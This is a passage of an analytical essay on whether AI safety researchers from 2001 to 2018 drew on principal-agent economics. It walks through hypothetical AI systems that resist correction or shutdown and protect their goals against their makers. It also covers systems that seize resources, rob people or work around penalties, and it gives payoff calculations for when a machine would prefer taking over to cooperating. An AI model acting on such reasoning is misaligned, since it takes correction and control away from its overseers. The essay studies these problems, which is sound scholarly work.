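Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked Hanson which models with a limited principal he had in mind. Hanson sent a link to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent." Dai reported that he found no such model in the five review papers Hanson had cited in his post or in a separate search. Hanson suggested adding "bounded rationality" to the search and linked to three papers. According to Dai, all three limited either the agent alone or both parties equally.

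Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson consulted several contract theorists for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and found two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists could build such a model but rarely need one for the questions they study. When economists study a gap in ability, the less able party is usually the agent, such as a customer who makes mistakes when dealing with a firm.

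A comment on their post pointed out that they had not described how they searched, so nobody could repeat the search or spot its gaps. The criticism is fair, and an absence is hard to prove. Still, Hanson had said the models existed, and he did not name one when Dai asked. Two papers would in any case be weak evidence for a general finding that a weak principal has little to fear.

### What Carlier and Davidson concluded

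Carlier and Davidson agreed with Christiano that his forecast did not require unusual rents. They thought agency theory might help estimate how large any rents would be. Rents should be higher for tasks that are more complex and harder to monitor. Competition should lower them, because copying an AI system is easy and a principal can choose among many otherwise identical agents, although easy coordination between copies would raise them, by Hanson's own list. A system that its owners switch off after each task may also have no way to save what it earns.

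They were less hopeful about the older scenario of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than people and pursues a badly specified goal. Here the disaster happens while the system is doing its assigned task, so agency rent is a better measure of the loss. But the principal does not know about the action that causes the disaster, and nearly all principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent but can't see which one it takes. These models exclude the accident by assumption, so they cannot show that it is unlikely.

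Carlier and Davidson gave the economist Daniel Garrett an example in which a principal rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide, believing that the only way to do so is to capture and store the gas. The system knows of a chemical reaction that would also reduce carbon dioxide but would indirectly kill everyone, so the principal has unknowingly created an incentive to kill everyone. Garrett suggested that economists pay little attention to this kind of unawareness because the conclusion follows so directly.

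Carlier and Davidson found a few papers on unawareness. In one, an employer does not realize that a worker can improve short-term results at the expense of later profits. The worker does so and the employer suffers, as is predictable from the setup. They concluded that such models would add little about AI because the uncertainty is in the assumptions. If a designer believes that a few terms in the objective will prevent every harmful action, an agency model cannot be used to check whether those terms are sufficient.

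Hanson disagreed in the comments. He wrote that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have had good reason to build better models if the ones that ignored this had failed to explain many real cases. He added that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions. He also denied having called agency research strong evidence against large rents, and said he had only stated who should bear the burden of argument.

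His defense of simple models is sound, but it does not answer the objection about the missing action. A supply-and-demand model can predict how a tax will change a price because someone can estimate the two curves beforehand. No one can make a similar estimate of the effect of an action they haven't thought of.

### Brittle models and a missing condition

Carlier and Davidson also called the models brittle, meaning that their conclusions depend heavily on details. They quoted the textbook *Contract Theory*, which says that "very few general results can be obtained about the form of optimal contracts." The contractor example is brittle because allowing a fine of 10 reduces the rent from 10 to nothing. Carlier and Davidson concluded that there is no general answer to how large AI agents' rents will be.

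Hanson replied that people have made this complaint about economics thousands of times and could make it about any theory. He was right that brittleness alone is no reason to ignore a field. But brittleness does weaken his own argument, because he had inferred modest rents for AI from modest rents in models of other relationships, and results that depend on details carry over less well to cases where the details differ.

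Dai's question exposed a gap in the other side's argument. Carlier and Davidson had written that agents *will* earn rents when interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect. Dai pointed to a standard model with both features and no rent, and they changed "will" to "could." They explained the difference mainly by competition between agents, but Dai still wanted a model that showed why imperfect monitoring creates rent. Laffont and Martimort supply one, in which rent also depends on a minimum on the agent's pay. For an AI system, the corresponding question is what its owner can take away from it.

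Carlier and Davidson thought the absence of wages mattered little, since an economic model could replace money with computing power or anything else an AI system might use for its own ends. They were more doubtful about models of delegation without pay, in which the principal limits the actions open to the agent. The AI equivalent is to confine a system so that it can affect the world only through approved channels. These models assume that the limits hold, but safety researchers mainly want to know whether they would hold against a very capable system.

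### Contracts that nobody can enforce

Armstrong's point about institutions led to the most confused part of the exchange, because people meant different things by "contract". Carlier and Davidson accepted that most agency models assume contracts can be enforced, and that this is implausible if AI systems become too powerful to punish. They thought the assumption was reasonable for systems about as capable as people, or where other powerful AI systems do the enforcing. They also argued that people would soon notice if they could not enforce contracts with AI systems, and would stop using those systems. A commenter answered that this assumes people would have a chance to learn from mistakes, which a sudden jump in ability or a long deception would remove. People might also keep using systems they could not control as long as the losses seemed small.

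Another commenter thought the whole dispute rested on a misunderstanding. Programmers don't sign agreements with software, the commenter argued, so the AI counterpart of a contract is the set of goals they build in. A system that protects its goals, as Omohundro predicted, enforces that contract strictly. In the following discussion, one participant agreed that the metaphor still made agency theory relevant.

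Treating an AI system's goals as its contract solves the enforcement problem, but the system will then enforce the contract even against programmers who have found a mistake and want to change the terms. This is the problem that corrigibility researchers started with. Human parties can renegotiate, usually by paying the other side to accept new terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that people may similarly have to "buy out" an advanced AI system by giving it an incentive to accept a corrected reward function, and that the first reward function affects how large the incentive must be. A system that expects a buyout may even act to increase the incentive needed.

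### How much could a modified model absorb?

Economists have modeled agents whom no court can restrain, so a missing court is not a fundamental obstacle. Eight years before Hanson wrote about the young monarch, Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and their Viziers*, analyzed a principal-agent game between a ruler and a chief adviser. A more competent vizier is more dangerous to the ruler because he is better at judging which plotters are worth joining. Weak rulers in particular therefore choose mediocre but loyal advisers. Threats have limited force, because a ruler can punish a traitor only after surviving the plot. Contrary to Hanson's summary of the research, abler agents are more of a problem in this model.

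In a paper in progress by Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, the vizier can seize power himself. Gehlbach explains in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* that an incompetent ruler may appoint no vizier, since the burden of preventing a coup would outweigh the value of the help. Most rulers who do appoint one avoid both the least and the most competent candidates, and only very able rulers can appoint very able viziers.

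A calculation simpler than either model shows why. Suppose the throne is worth 100 to a vizier and a failed coup costs him 50. If a coup would succeed with probability *p*, he stays loyal only if his pay is at least 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*).

| Vizier | Chance that a coup succeeds | Value of his work to the ruler | Pay needed for loyalty | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 0.2 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
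| Able | 0.6 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Brilliant | 0.9 | 80 | 85 | −5 |

The ruler does best with the mediocre vizier and would rather have no vizier than the brilliant one. The vizier's rent grows with his ability to overthrow the ruler, and no court enforces their agreement. A modified agency model can therefore deal with weak principals, as Carlier and Davidson hoped, and with unenforceable contracts, which they doubted it could.

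The ruler in this calculation never suffers a disaster on average, however, because he knows *p* and can decline to hire. A commenter on Hanson's post had made the general point that a fully rational principal never does worse than he would by not delegating. The disaster comes when the ruler mistakes the brilliant vizier for the mediocre one, pays him nothing, and loses the throne nine times in ten. A model can allow for a ruler who knows he might be wrong, and can explain why he might take the risk anyway, for instance during a war with a neighbor who has a brilliant vizier. But the ruler cannot learn from it how likely he is to be wrong, or what a vizier might do that he has never imagined.

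A more basic difference between hiring and designing is that a designer may have some control over what the agent wants. All these models take the vizier's desire for the throne as given. If the ruler could choose how much the vizier wanted it, he would choose zero, and the model would have nothing left to explain. A model useful to a programmer would also have to describe how far a maker can control what an agent comes to want. Economists who study employees had little reason to write such a description, and Soares and colleagues did not have one either.

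## What the founding texts cited, 2001 to 2015

Critics and defenders of the early papers both make assumptions about what AI safety researchers took from economics, and the papers' reference lists are a partial check on those assumptions. The relevant works run from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 to the corrigibility paper in 2015. Later authors cited the earlier works heavily, so they could easily have overlooked a literature that the first texts left out.

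A grade of 0 needs stronger evidence than the other grades because it is a claim about the whole text, whereas a single passage can show that a work reaches grade 1 or 2. Seven works get no grade because the only available evidence on them is an abstract, a summary, an opening page or someone else's citation.

### Omohundro and the single chooser

Omohundro drew on economics more openly than anyone else in this group. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improving systems converge on a design that comes from John von Neumann's work on the foundations of microeconomics. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he added that such systems will come to represent their goals as economic utility functions.

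In a ten-minute conference talk in March 2008, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explained why he expected a system that can inspect and rewrite itself to end up close to the rational agent of economics. An agent that does not behave as if it maximizes expected utility can lose resources and get nothing in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in a circle, and anyone who notices can charge for each leg of the trip. Competitors put pressure on an irrational agent only where they have found a weakness to exploit, but a system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove its other weaknesses too.

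The other agents in Omohundro's argument are bookmakers and rivals. None of them has given the system a job, so the argument has no principal. People reappear in his example of a chess-playing robot, but mainly as a threat to it, because they might switch it off. Omohundro asked how to design the robot carefully, whereas economists would ask what its owner could offer it, or observe about it, to make it behave.

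Omohundro also anticipated part of what Soares and colleagues later wrote about penalties. He said that if programmers made a system feel revulsion at the thought of changing its own code, the system would treat the revulsion as one more obstacle and might build a second program to make the changes for it.

In a 2012 chapter for the Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, Omohundro worked through a longer example, in which a chess robot robs people at cash machines to pay for chess books and computing time. The programmers lower its utility whenever it comes within ten feet of a cash machine, so it robs people from ten feet away. If they teach it that stealing money is wrong, it may steal something else or find a way of taking money that doesn't count as stealing. If they forbid it to use force, it may hire other people to do so. The chapter does not mention the economics of delegation,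 although a robot that hires people is a principal with agents of its own.

### A textbook with the right chapter in it

The 2012 chapter twice cites *Microeconomic Theory* (1995), a standard graduate textbook by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green. Omohundro recommends it as a modern treatment of expected utility theory and as a source of arguments for rational behavior. Chapter 6 of the textbook covers choice under uncertainty. Chapter 14, "The Principal-Agent Problem," covers hidden actions and hidden information.

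This book contains a full introduction to contract theory, so anyone who owned it could easily find the subject, even as an outsider. The citation doesn't show whether Omohundro read chapter 14 or thought it irrelevant, because people often cite a textbook of nearly a thousand pages for one part of it. The citation gets grade 0 because he uses the book only for the theory of individual decision-making.

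He did cite work on incentives elsewhere in the chapter. He mentioned Abraham Neyman's 1985 result that two simple machines can cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a book by the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis on the origins of human cooperation. Both concern cooperation among players or members of a group, and neither is a source on delegated tasks.

The chapter also contains a formal model of design, which is useful for seeing what Omohundro left out. A designer chooses a machine from a class of machines with limited computing power. Each machine has a rule T for updating its internal state *x* after each sensation *S*, and a rule A for choosing an action in each state. The designer picks the two rules that maximize

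Σ U(S₁, …, S_N) · P(S₁, …, S_N | A(x₁), …, A(x_N)).

The sum runs over all possible sequences of sensations. U is the designer's utility function, and P gives the designer's beliefs about what the machine will encounter if it acts in a certain way.

The company in the contractor example could choose only the bonus and had to allow for the contractor's response. Omohundro's designer has complete control, because the machine follows the rules it was built with. His chess robot pursues its own goal against everyone else's wishes, so its maker barely controls it. Contract theory mostly studies the cases in between, where a principal has some influence over an agent with other aims, and Omohundro has no model of those.

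Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, suggested that a system very short of resources might accept more in exchange for changing its goals, for instance to promote a marketer's products. Suppose a chess robot has enough computing power to play ten games, and a marketer offers it enough for thirty if it spends half of its resources on advertising. The robot accepts because it can then play fifteen games, which is better than ten by its original standard. An economist would recognize the condition that an agent must do at least as well with the deal as without it. Omohundro treated such bargains as rare exceptions to the rule that systems protect their goals, and did not ask how much the marketer should offer. For the general problem, he recommended building systems with cooperative goals and creating laws and means of enforcement like those that restrain human criminals.

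### Deals with a system that might win

Carl Shulman, an AI safety researcher, took Omohundro's argument in a more economic direction. According to a summary of Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, a system that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of doing so, has less reason to fight than a very powerful one. It has to compare the value of cooperating with the values of winning and losing. If it would win with probability *p*, it cooperates when

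value of cooperation ≥ *p* × value of winning + (1 − *p*) × value of losing.

This is the same condition that kept the vizier loyal in the earlier example. Shulman proposed that people could meet it either by building systems whose demand for resources is easy to satisfy, or by credibly committing to narrow the gap between what a system gains by cooperating and what it gains by winning.

The first proposal can greatly reduce what people have to give up. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the system, losing is worth nothing, and it would win with probability 0.6. People then have to offer it something worth 60. If its utility rises in proportion to its share of the world's resources, they must give up 60 percent of those resources. If 1 percent is already worth 95 to the system, they can give it that and keep the rest. The manuscript cannot be graded without its text and references, but its argument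 is about incentives, and it dates from about five years before the corrigibility paper.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) cites Shulman on a related point. Bostrom argues that agents usually protect their final goals but sometimes have a reason to change them. An agent may miss good deals because potential partners don't trust it to keep its side. It could solve this by adopting a final goal of honoring its commitments and letting others verify the change. Agents able to change their goals openly could enforce deals among themselves.

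A way to make binding commitments would substitute for a court, and the lack of a court became a major issue in the later debate over whether agency theory applied to AI. Economists had studied commitment since at least Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), but Bostrom refers the reader only to Shulman's manuscript. None of the 22 references in his paper is from economics, although he uses economic ideas such as discounting and the value of information. More of the references are to philosophers, including David Lewis and Michael Smith on whether a belief can motivate action without a desire.

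Bostrom also disagreed with part of Omohundro's economic argument. He noted that an agent loses little by having inconsistent beliefs if it expects to meet no clever bookmakers or refuses all bets, so it may have no reason to correct them. This objection weakens the claim that every capable system will become the rational agent described in economics, but it does not involve a principal.

At the end of the paper, Bostrom considers something close to incentive pay. People might be able to arrange matters so that an AI system best pursues its goal by promoting human welfare, but he warns against relying on this. A system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will cooperate while cooperation yields more digits, and will destroy people when that would yield more. A contract theorist would agree that an incentive works only in the circumstances it was designed for, and would probably then ask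 how many circumstances a better contract could cover. The paper gets grade 0 because Bostrom neither mentions delegation nor cites anything on it.

### Bostrom's two agency problems

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the exception among these works. Chapter 9 describes two principal-agent problems that arise when a group tries to build a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human. In the first, the project's sponsor is the principal and the developers are the agents, who may not act in the sponsor's interest. Bostrom notes that economists have studied this kind of problem extensively, and an endnote cites Laffont and Martimort's textbook on incentives. He thinks ordinary management measures, such as background checks and independent auditors, can deal with it.

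In the second problem, the project is the principal and the machine is the agent. Bostrom calls this the control problem, and he thinks it needs new techniques. One reason is that a machine may behave well while it is weak and turn against its makers once it is strong, so they learn little by observing it during development.

The endnote puts the book at grade 2 or higher. It is also evidence against the simplest version of the reinvention charge, that nobody in AI safety had heard of the economics. Bostrom knew the literature existed, used its name for the problem and cited a standard textbook, although he cited it when discussing the human developers, not the machine.

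Bostrom's reason for separating the two problems is weaker than it looks, because people's track records can be unreliable too, as Sobel's 1985 model of reputation had shown. The more important difference is that a company can usually survive a disloyal employee, whereas Bostrom was worried about a machine that nobody could stop.

### Reward tokens and the threat of dismissal

Bostrom did consider incentives for the machine itself. In one scheme, the machine's goal is to collect cryptographic reward tokens, which it cannot forge and its makers give it for good work. Each token gives the machine 99 percent of the utility it has yet to gain. If its maximum utility is 1, the first token brings it to 0.99, the second to 0.9999, and *n* tokens to 1 − 0.01ⁿ.

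Suppose the machine could try to seize the whole supply of tokens, with a 2 percent risk of failing and getting none. If it cooperated, it would get one token, with a 1 percent risk of getting none.

- Taking over is worth 0.98 × 1 = 0.98.
- Cooperating is worth 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801.

The machine cooperates, although a successful takeover would give it every token. This result depends on how quickly additional tokens lose value to the machine. If every token were worth the same and there were a thousand of them, a takeover would be worth 980 tokens on average and cooperation less than one.

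The same comparison applies after the first token, because the second again provides 99 percent of the remaining value. If the machine keeps its first token even when a takeover fails, cooperating is worth 0.999801 and taking over is worth 0.9998. The difference is only one millionth, but an agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the better option however small the difference.

Economists have a similar model of wages. In 1984 Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz analyzed companies that pay more than they need to attract workers, so that workers have something to lose by being fired. In a one-period version, suppose the effort of careful work is as bad for the worker as losing 10 in pay, a careless worker has a 25 percent chance of being caught and dismissed without pay, and the worker would earn nothing elsewhere. At wage *w*, careful work is worth *w* − 10 to the worker, and careless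 work is worth 0.75*w* on average. The wage therefore has to be at least 40 for careful work to be as good for the worker as careless work, and at 40 the worker is 30 better off than without the job. If the company doubles the chance of catching a careless worker, a wage of 20 is enough and the worker's gain falls to 10.

Both schemes give the agent something valuable that it risks losing through misconduct. The company pays the 30 out of its own money, but a token costs the machine's makers almost nothing. The makers can also choose how quickly the machine's utility levels off as its reward grows, whereas no employer can make a worker almost fully satisfied with the first month's pay.

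The threat of punishment is less reliable against a machine. A careless worker who escapes detection saves some effort, and the company can still dismiss that worker next month. A machine that takes over has removed the people who could have punished it. The 2 percent risk therefore depends on the machine's abilities as well as its makers' precautions, and it will shrink as the machine improves. At a risk of 1.5 percent, taking over is worth 0.985, which is more than 0.9801. The makers can respond by promising two tokens, since 0.99 × 0.9999 is about 0.9899. But once a takeover is no riskier than cooperation, no finite number of tokens is enough.

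The machine also has to believe its makers. Part of the 1 percent risk in cooperating is the chance that the makers will take the work and withhold the token, and the machine has no court to turn to. If it puts that chance at 3 percent, cooperating for one token is worth at most 0.9603, and it prefers the takeover. Bostrom's scheme also assumes that programmers can make a machine want tokens in exactly this way, which requires much of the control over its goals that they were missing.

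The token scheme is a form of incentive pay, but it does not raise the book to grade 3 because it resembles an economic model without using one.

### The eight references of the corrigibility paper

"Corrigibility", by Soares and colleagues, cites eight works. Five are by people writing about the risks of advanced AI: two by Bostrom, and one each by Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, who also co-wrote the paper. Another describes an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to produce an oscillator but turned the tracks of a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The paper cites the philosopher David Lewis's 1981 article on causal decision theory because utility indifference can give an agent a reason to avoid bad news instead of the bad event.

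The only economics work the paper cites is von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), in a footnote defining a rational agent. The paper never mentions the principal-agent problem, so it gets grade 0. Its correcting term has parts called a bonus and a penalty, but the paper does not connect them with pay.

Soares and colleagues cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and take two terms from it. They use "treacherous turn" for a machine that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well, and "perverse instantiation" for an outcome that satisfies the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. They do not take up the "second principal-agent problem", Bostrom's name for the general problem their paper addresses. Their workshop paper has only ten pages and eight references, so the missing economics would mean little if they had not already met the comparison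 in Bostrom's book.

The reference list leads back to earlier work that is harder to assess. For utility indifference, the paper cites a forthcoming article by Armstrong rather than his 2010 report on the same method. It cites Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter as a source for the claim that rational agents resist changes to their preferences. Armstrong's 2010 report and Yudkowsky's chapter get no grade, and neither do Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004).

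### MIRI's technical agenda

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a longer document from the same months, gives better evidence. It sets out the research plan of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which includes corrigibility as a topic. None of the 56 works it cites is on contract theory, although they include Edgar Allan Poe's 1836 essay on a chess-playing automaton and British and American military standards for software.

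The agenda does use the term "moral hazard", for the danger of giving a few human operators total control over a superintelligent machine. This is closer to the everyday sense of a temptation to do wrong than to the economic sense of hidden action, so it does not count as naming the principal-agent problem, and the agenda gets grade 0.

Soares and Fallenstein cite one article from an economics journal, Elchanan Ben-Porath's 1997 paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, for backward induction, in which a player predicts how others will respond to each possible move and then chooses the best move. They call this a naive tool for reasoning about a smarter agent. If a machine could work out everything its successor would do, the successor would not be more intelligent than the machine.

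Their objection also applies to contract theory, though they don't mention it. The company in the contractor example used backward induction to set its bonus, and a principal who cannot predict the agent's response cannot do the same. MIRI's researchers had the beginnings of a serious argument against relying on contract models, similar to the one Carlier and Davidson made about unknown actions in 2020. If they had stated it in 2014, critics would have had a specific argument to answer.

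Soares and Fallenstein also explain in the agenda how they chose their topics. They wanted "uncrowded" problems, so they left out program verification, which an active community was already studying. They judged that the remaining topics were "certainly not very crowded." For corrigibility, that judgment depends on which research counts as part of the field. Hardly anyone was studying how to write a utility function for a machine with a shutdown button, but many economists were studying agents who hide their aims from the people they work for. Soares and Fallenstein do not discuss in the agenda whether the economists' work should count.

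They had probably also noticed the comparison with economics. In the section on corrigibility, Soares and Fallenstein cite chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* for the difficulty of restricting what a very capable machine can do. Bostrom introduces the two agency problems in that chapter. Soares and Fallenstein are also the first two names on the corrigibility paper. They may have forgotten or skimmed the passage, but more likely they saw the comparison and did not think it worth pursuing. Bostrom had, after all, told his readers that the machine version of the problem needed new techniques.

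Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield later read these texts differently. In their account, Omohundro, Bostrom, and Soares and colleagues concentrated on "strongly strategic" systems, which might rewrite their reward functions, alter their hardware or manipulate people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that it is also useful to treat more ordinary AI systems as strategic. On that reading, the early researchers had mainly studied the most extreme agents, for which contracts seem least promising.

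| Work | Economics in it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky 2001, 2004, 2008 | Full texts and references not available | None given |
| Omohundro 2007, 2008 | Utility theory from microeconomics, according to the abstracts | None given |
| Shulman 2010 | Incentives to cooperate and credible commitments, according to a summary | None given |
| Armstrong 2010 | Full text and references not available | None given |
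| Omohundro 2012 | Expected utility theory; a textbook with a chapter on the principal-agent problem | 0 |
| Bostrom 2012 | Discounting and commitment, with no economic source | 0 |
| Bostrom 2014 | Names two principal-agent problems and cites Laffont and Martimort | At least 2 |
| Soares and Fallenstein 2014 | One article on backward induction | 0 |
| Soares and colleagues 2015 | Von Neumann and Morgenstern | 0 |

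Because some grades are missing, it is unclear who first made the connection. Shulman's manuscript and Armstrong's report are the most likely places to find an earlier citation, since the first is about bargaining with a machine and the second is about compensating it. A reference to contract theory in either would show that someone in this small circle had looked at the economics by 2010. It would also make ignorance a less likely explanation for why the corrigibility paper doesn't mention contract theory.

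## What the papers of 2016 to 2018 cited

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, whose ninth chapter cites a standard textbook on incentives, had been out for more than a year when the next papers on these subjects appeared in 2016. Of seven papers from 2016 to 2018, four get grade 0, two get grade 2 and one gets grade 3. Christiano's 2017 post on corrigibility, like Armstrong's 2010 report, gets no grade.

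### Resources, interruptions and accidents

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned Omohundro's argument about resources into theorems. In their model, the universe has separate regions, and an agent can take resources from one region and use them in another. Suppose the agent can reach a utility of 100 elsewhere without touching the region where people live, and 130 with that region's resources, which it can take without any lasting loss. If the agent is indifferent to the people's region, every optimal plan involves taking the resources. Even if the agent cares a little about the region, so that its state changes the agent's utility by at most 20, taking the resources is still best, because 130 is more than 100 + 20.

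Some writers had predicted that intelligent machines would trade with people rather than use force, because both sides gain from trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied that an agent will trade only as long as it gains more that way than by force. Their argument uses economics, but it concerns strangers who may exchange goods, and nobody in the model has given the agent a job. They also cite Herbert Simon's 1956 article for the idea of an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, but they don't cite his formal model of employment, published five years earlier. The paper gets grade 0.

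The same year, Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* studied a robot that learns from experience while a person occasionally stops it. MIRI's announcement, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), called the work a new angle of attack on corrigibility. In the main example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it indoors. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner wanted the boxes carried in.

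Orseau and Armstrong make the robot learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Some common learning methods, such as Q-learning, already work this way. Q-learning rates each action as if the best available action will follow it, so an interruption does not lower the rating. A related method, Sarsa, rates actions by what the robot actually did next, including what people forced it to do, so the robot learns to avoid interruptions. A small change to Sarsa removes the problem.

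This result illustrates that a designer has options an employer lacks, since no contract could make a worker forget that the boss may walk in. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the operator has given the robot the correct reward function, so there is no conflict over goals and agency theory had little to offer them. Their paper cites no economics and gets grade 0.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used more economics than either of these papers, but none of it concerned delegation. It described five kinds of accident, using an office-cleaning robot as its example. If the robot's designers reward it for using up cleaning supplies, because cleaning normally uses them up, it may pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues connected this with Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target.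 They also compared harmful side effects to negative externalities, and recommended methods from econometrics for models that leave part of the data unexplained. When they wrote about machine learning "with contracts", they meant contracts in software engineering, which are guarantees about how a component will behave.

Amodei and colleagues came closest to agency theory in a footnote on hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level system delegates tasks to subsystems and gives them artificial rewards for completing the tasks. They noticed that the subsystems might not serve the top-level system's real goals, just as that system might not serve people's, and suggested that the parallel might be fruitful. Economists had models of this arrangement too. In 1986 Jean Tirole analyzed one in which a supervisor and a worker may collude against the owner. The footnote compares machines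 with other machines and doesn't mention employers or principals, so it falls just short of grade 1. The main text never names the principal-agent problem, and the paper gets grade 0.

### A game in which both sides want the same thing

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks at the economics of delegation. It defines value alignment as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. Only the human knows what the reward depends on, and the robot has to learn it from the human's behavior. The formal definition calls the players "a human or principal" and "a robot or agent."

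In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the human and a paperclip 0.49. Counting only the human's own items, the best choice is two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that takes this choice at face value concludes that the human much prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 to teach the robot to make a choice worth 4.1 more.

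The related work section covers three subjects, including principal-agent models. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Kerr's article on rewarding the wrong thing as evidence that people have alignment problems too, Jensen and Meckling for the principal-agent problem, and a 1998 survey by the economist Robert Gibbons for the models and their uses. They then distinguish their own problem from the one economists study, in which the parties do not cooperate because people have desires of their own. In AI, they argue, misalignment arises "entirely from the information asymmetry between the principal and the agent", since anyone who could write down the correct reward function could program it into the machine.

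This is the same distinction between hiring an agent and designing one, and it has the same weakness, but here the paper cites the theory it rejects.

The private information is also on the opposite side from the contractor example, because here only the principal knows what the principal wants. Since the players share goals but have unequal knowledge, the game is closer to Marschak and Radner's theory of teams, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not cite. The paper gets grade 2.

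The same four researchers returned to the comparison in a second paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). It studies a robot that could disable its off switch but has a reason not to, because a sensible human's decision to press the switch is evidence of what the human wants. The researchers liken the human to a company and the robot to an employee, cite Kerr and Gibbons, and repeat that an artificial agent has no inherent conflict with its principal.

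In the June 2017 version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add a comparison with incomplete contracts. They write that designers cannot specify in advance a reward function that is right in every situation, and call this directly analogous to the incompleteness in a 2009 article by Tirole. They don't develop the point, and the paper gets grade 2. But the comparison shows that computer scientists had connected misspecified rewards with incomplete contracts before any professor of law and economics joined them as an author.

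They probably did not get the idea from Bostrom. Neither paper cites Laffont and Martimort, the textbook cited in his endnote, and *The Off-Switch Game* does not cite *Superintelligence*. The papers by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Orseau and Armstrong, and Amodei and colleagues all cite *Superintelligence*, and all three get grade 0.

### A zero from authors who knew the economics

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that treats its reward function as evidence about what its designer wanted, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In one example, the designer trains the robot on a map of dirt and grass, then sends it to a map where 5 percent of the squares are lava. Any reward value for lava would have produced the same behavior in training, so the robot can't tell from its reward function whether lava is harmful.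 It plans for the worst case and goes around the lava. The drawback is that it would also avoid unexpected things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reason much like a judge who asks what the parties to a contract were thinking of when they signed it, but they do not draw that comparison. The only economics they cite comes from finance: Harry Markowitz on choosing a portfolio, and Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev on the risk of large losses. The paper gets grade 0.

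Four of its five authors had cited principal-agent research in *The Off-Switch Game* only months earlier. They got this grade because they did not need that literature for a paper about inference, not because they were unaware of it. Other authors' zeros, including those of Soares and colleagues in 2015, may not mean they were unaware of it either.

### Why rewards are incomplete in the same way as contracts

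Hadfield-Menell then wrote *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) with Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics at the University of Southern California. It is the only one of these papers that is mainly about contract theory.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from what economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Such a contract would align the agent with the principal perfectly, but in practice people can hardly ever write one. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. They argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons:

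| Why contracts are incomplete | Why reward functions are wrong |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every circumstance | The designers cannot either, so the system causes side effects |
| Working out and drafting more terms is costly | More design and engineering is costly |
| A court could not observe or verify something that matters | Nobody knows how to make a system learn something that matters |
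| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | The designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gaps | The designers expect a third party to fill the gaps |
| A party leaves a gap for strategic reasons | Designers hide information from a system, or a system protects its reward |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable." They want AI researchers to look for the best incomplete reward function, as economists look for the best incomplete contract, instead of treating each gap as a mistake.

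The last row is the weakest parallel, as the paper partly acknowledges, because people don't bargain with machines over rewards. One party to a contract may keep quiet about a gap because the other would demand a better price if it knew, but designers usually hide information from a learning system to help it perform better in new settings. The parallel is closer for a future system that expects people to rewrite its reward function and withholds information to stop them.

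Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield contrast the strongly strategic systems of the earlier literature, which might resist correction, with weakly strategic ones. The latter, such as the boat that circled for points, merely score well on their own measure at people's expense. The two kinds differ more in ability than in motive, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw separate lessons for each.

### Lessons for ordinary systems

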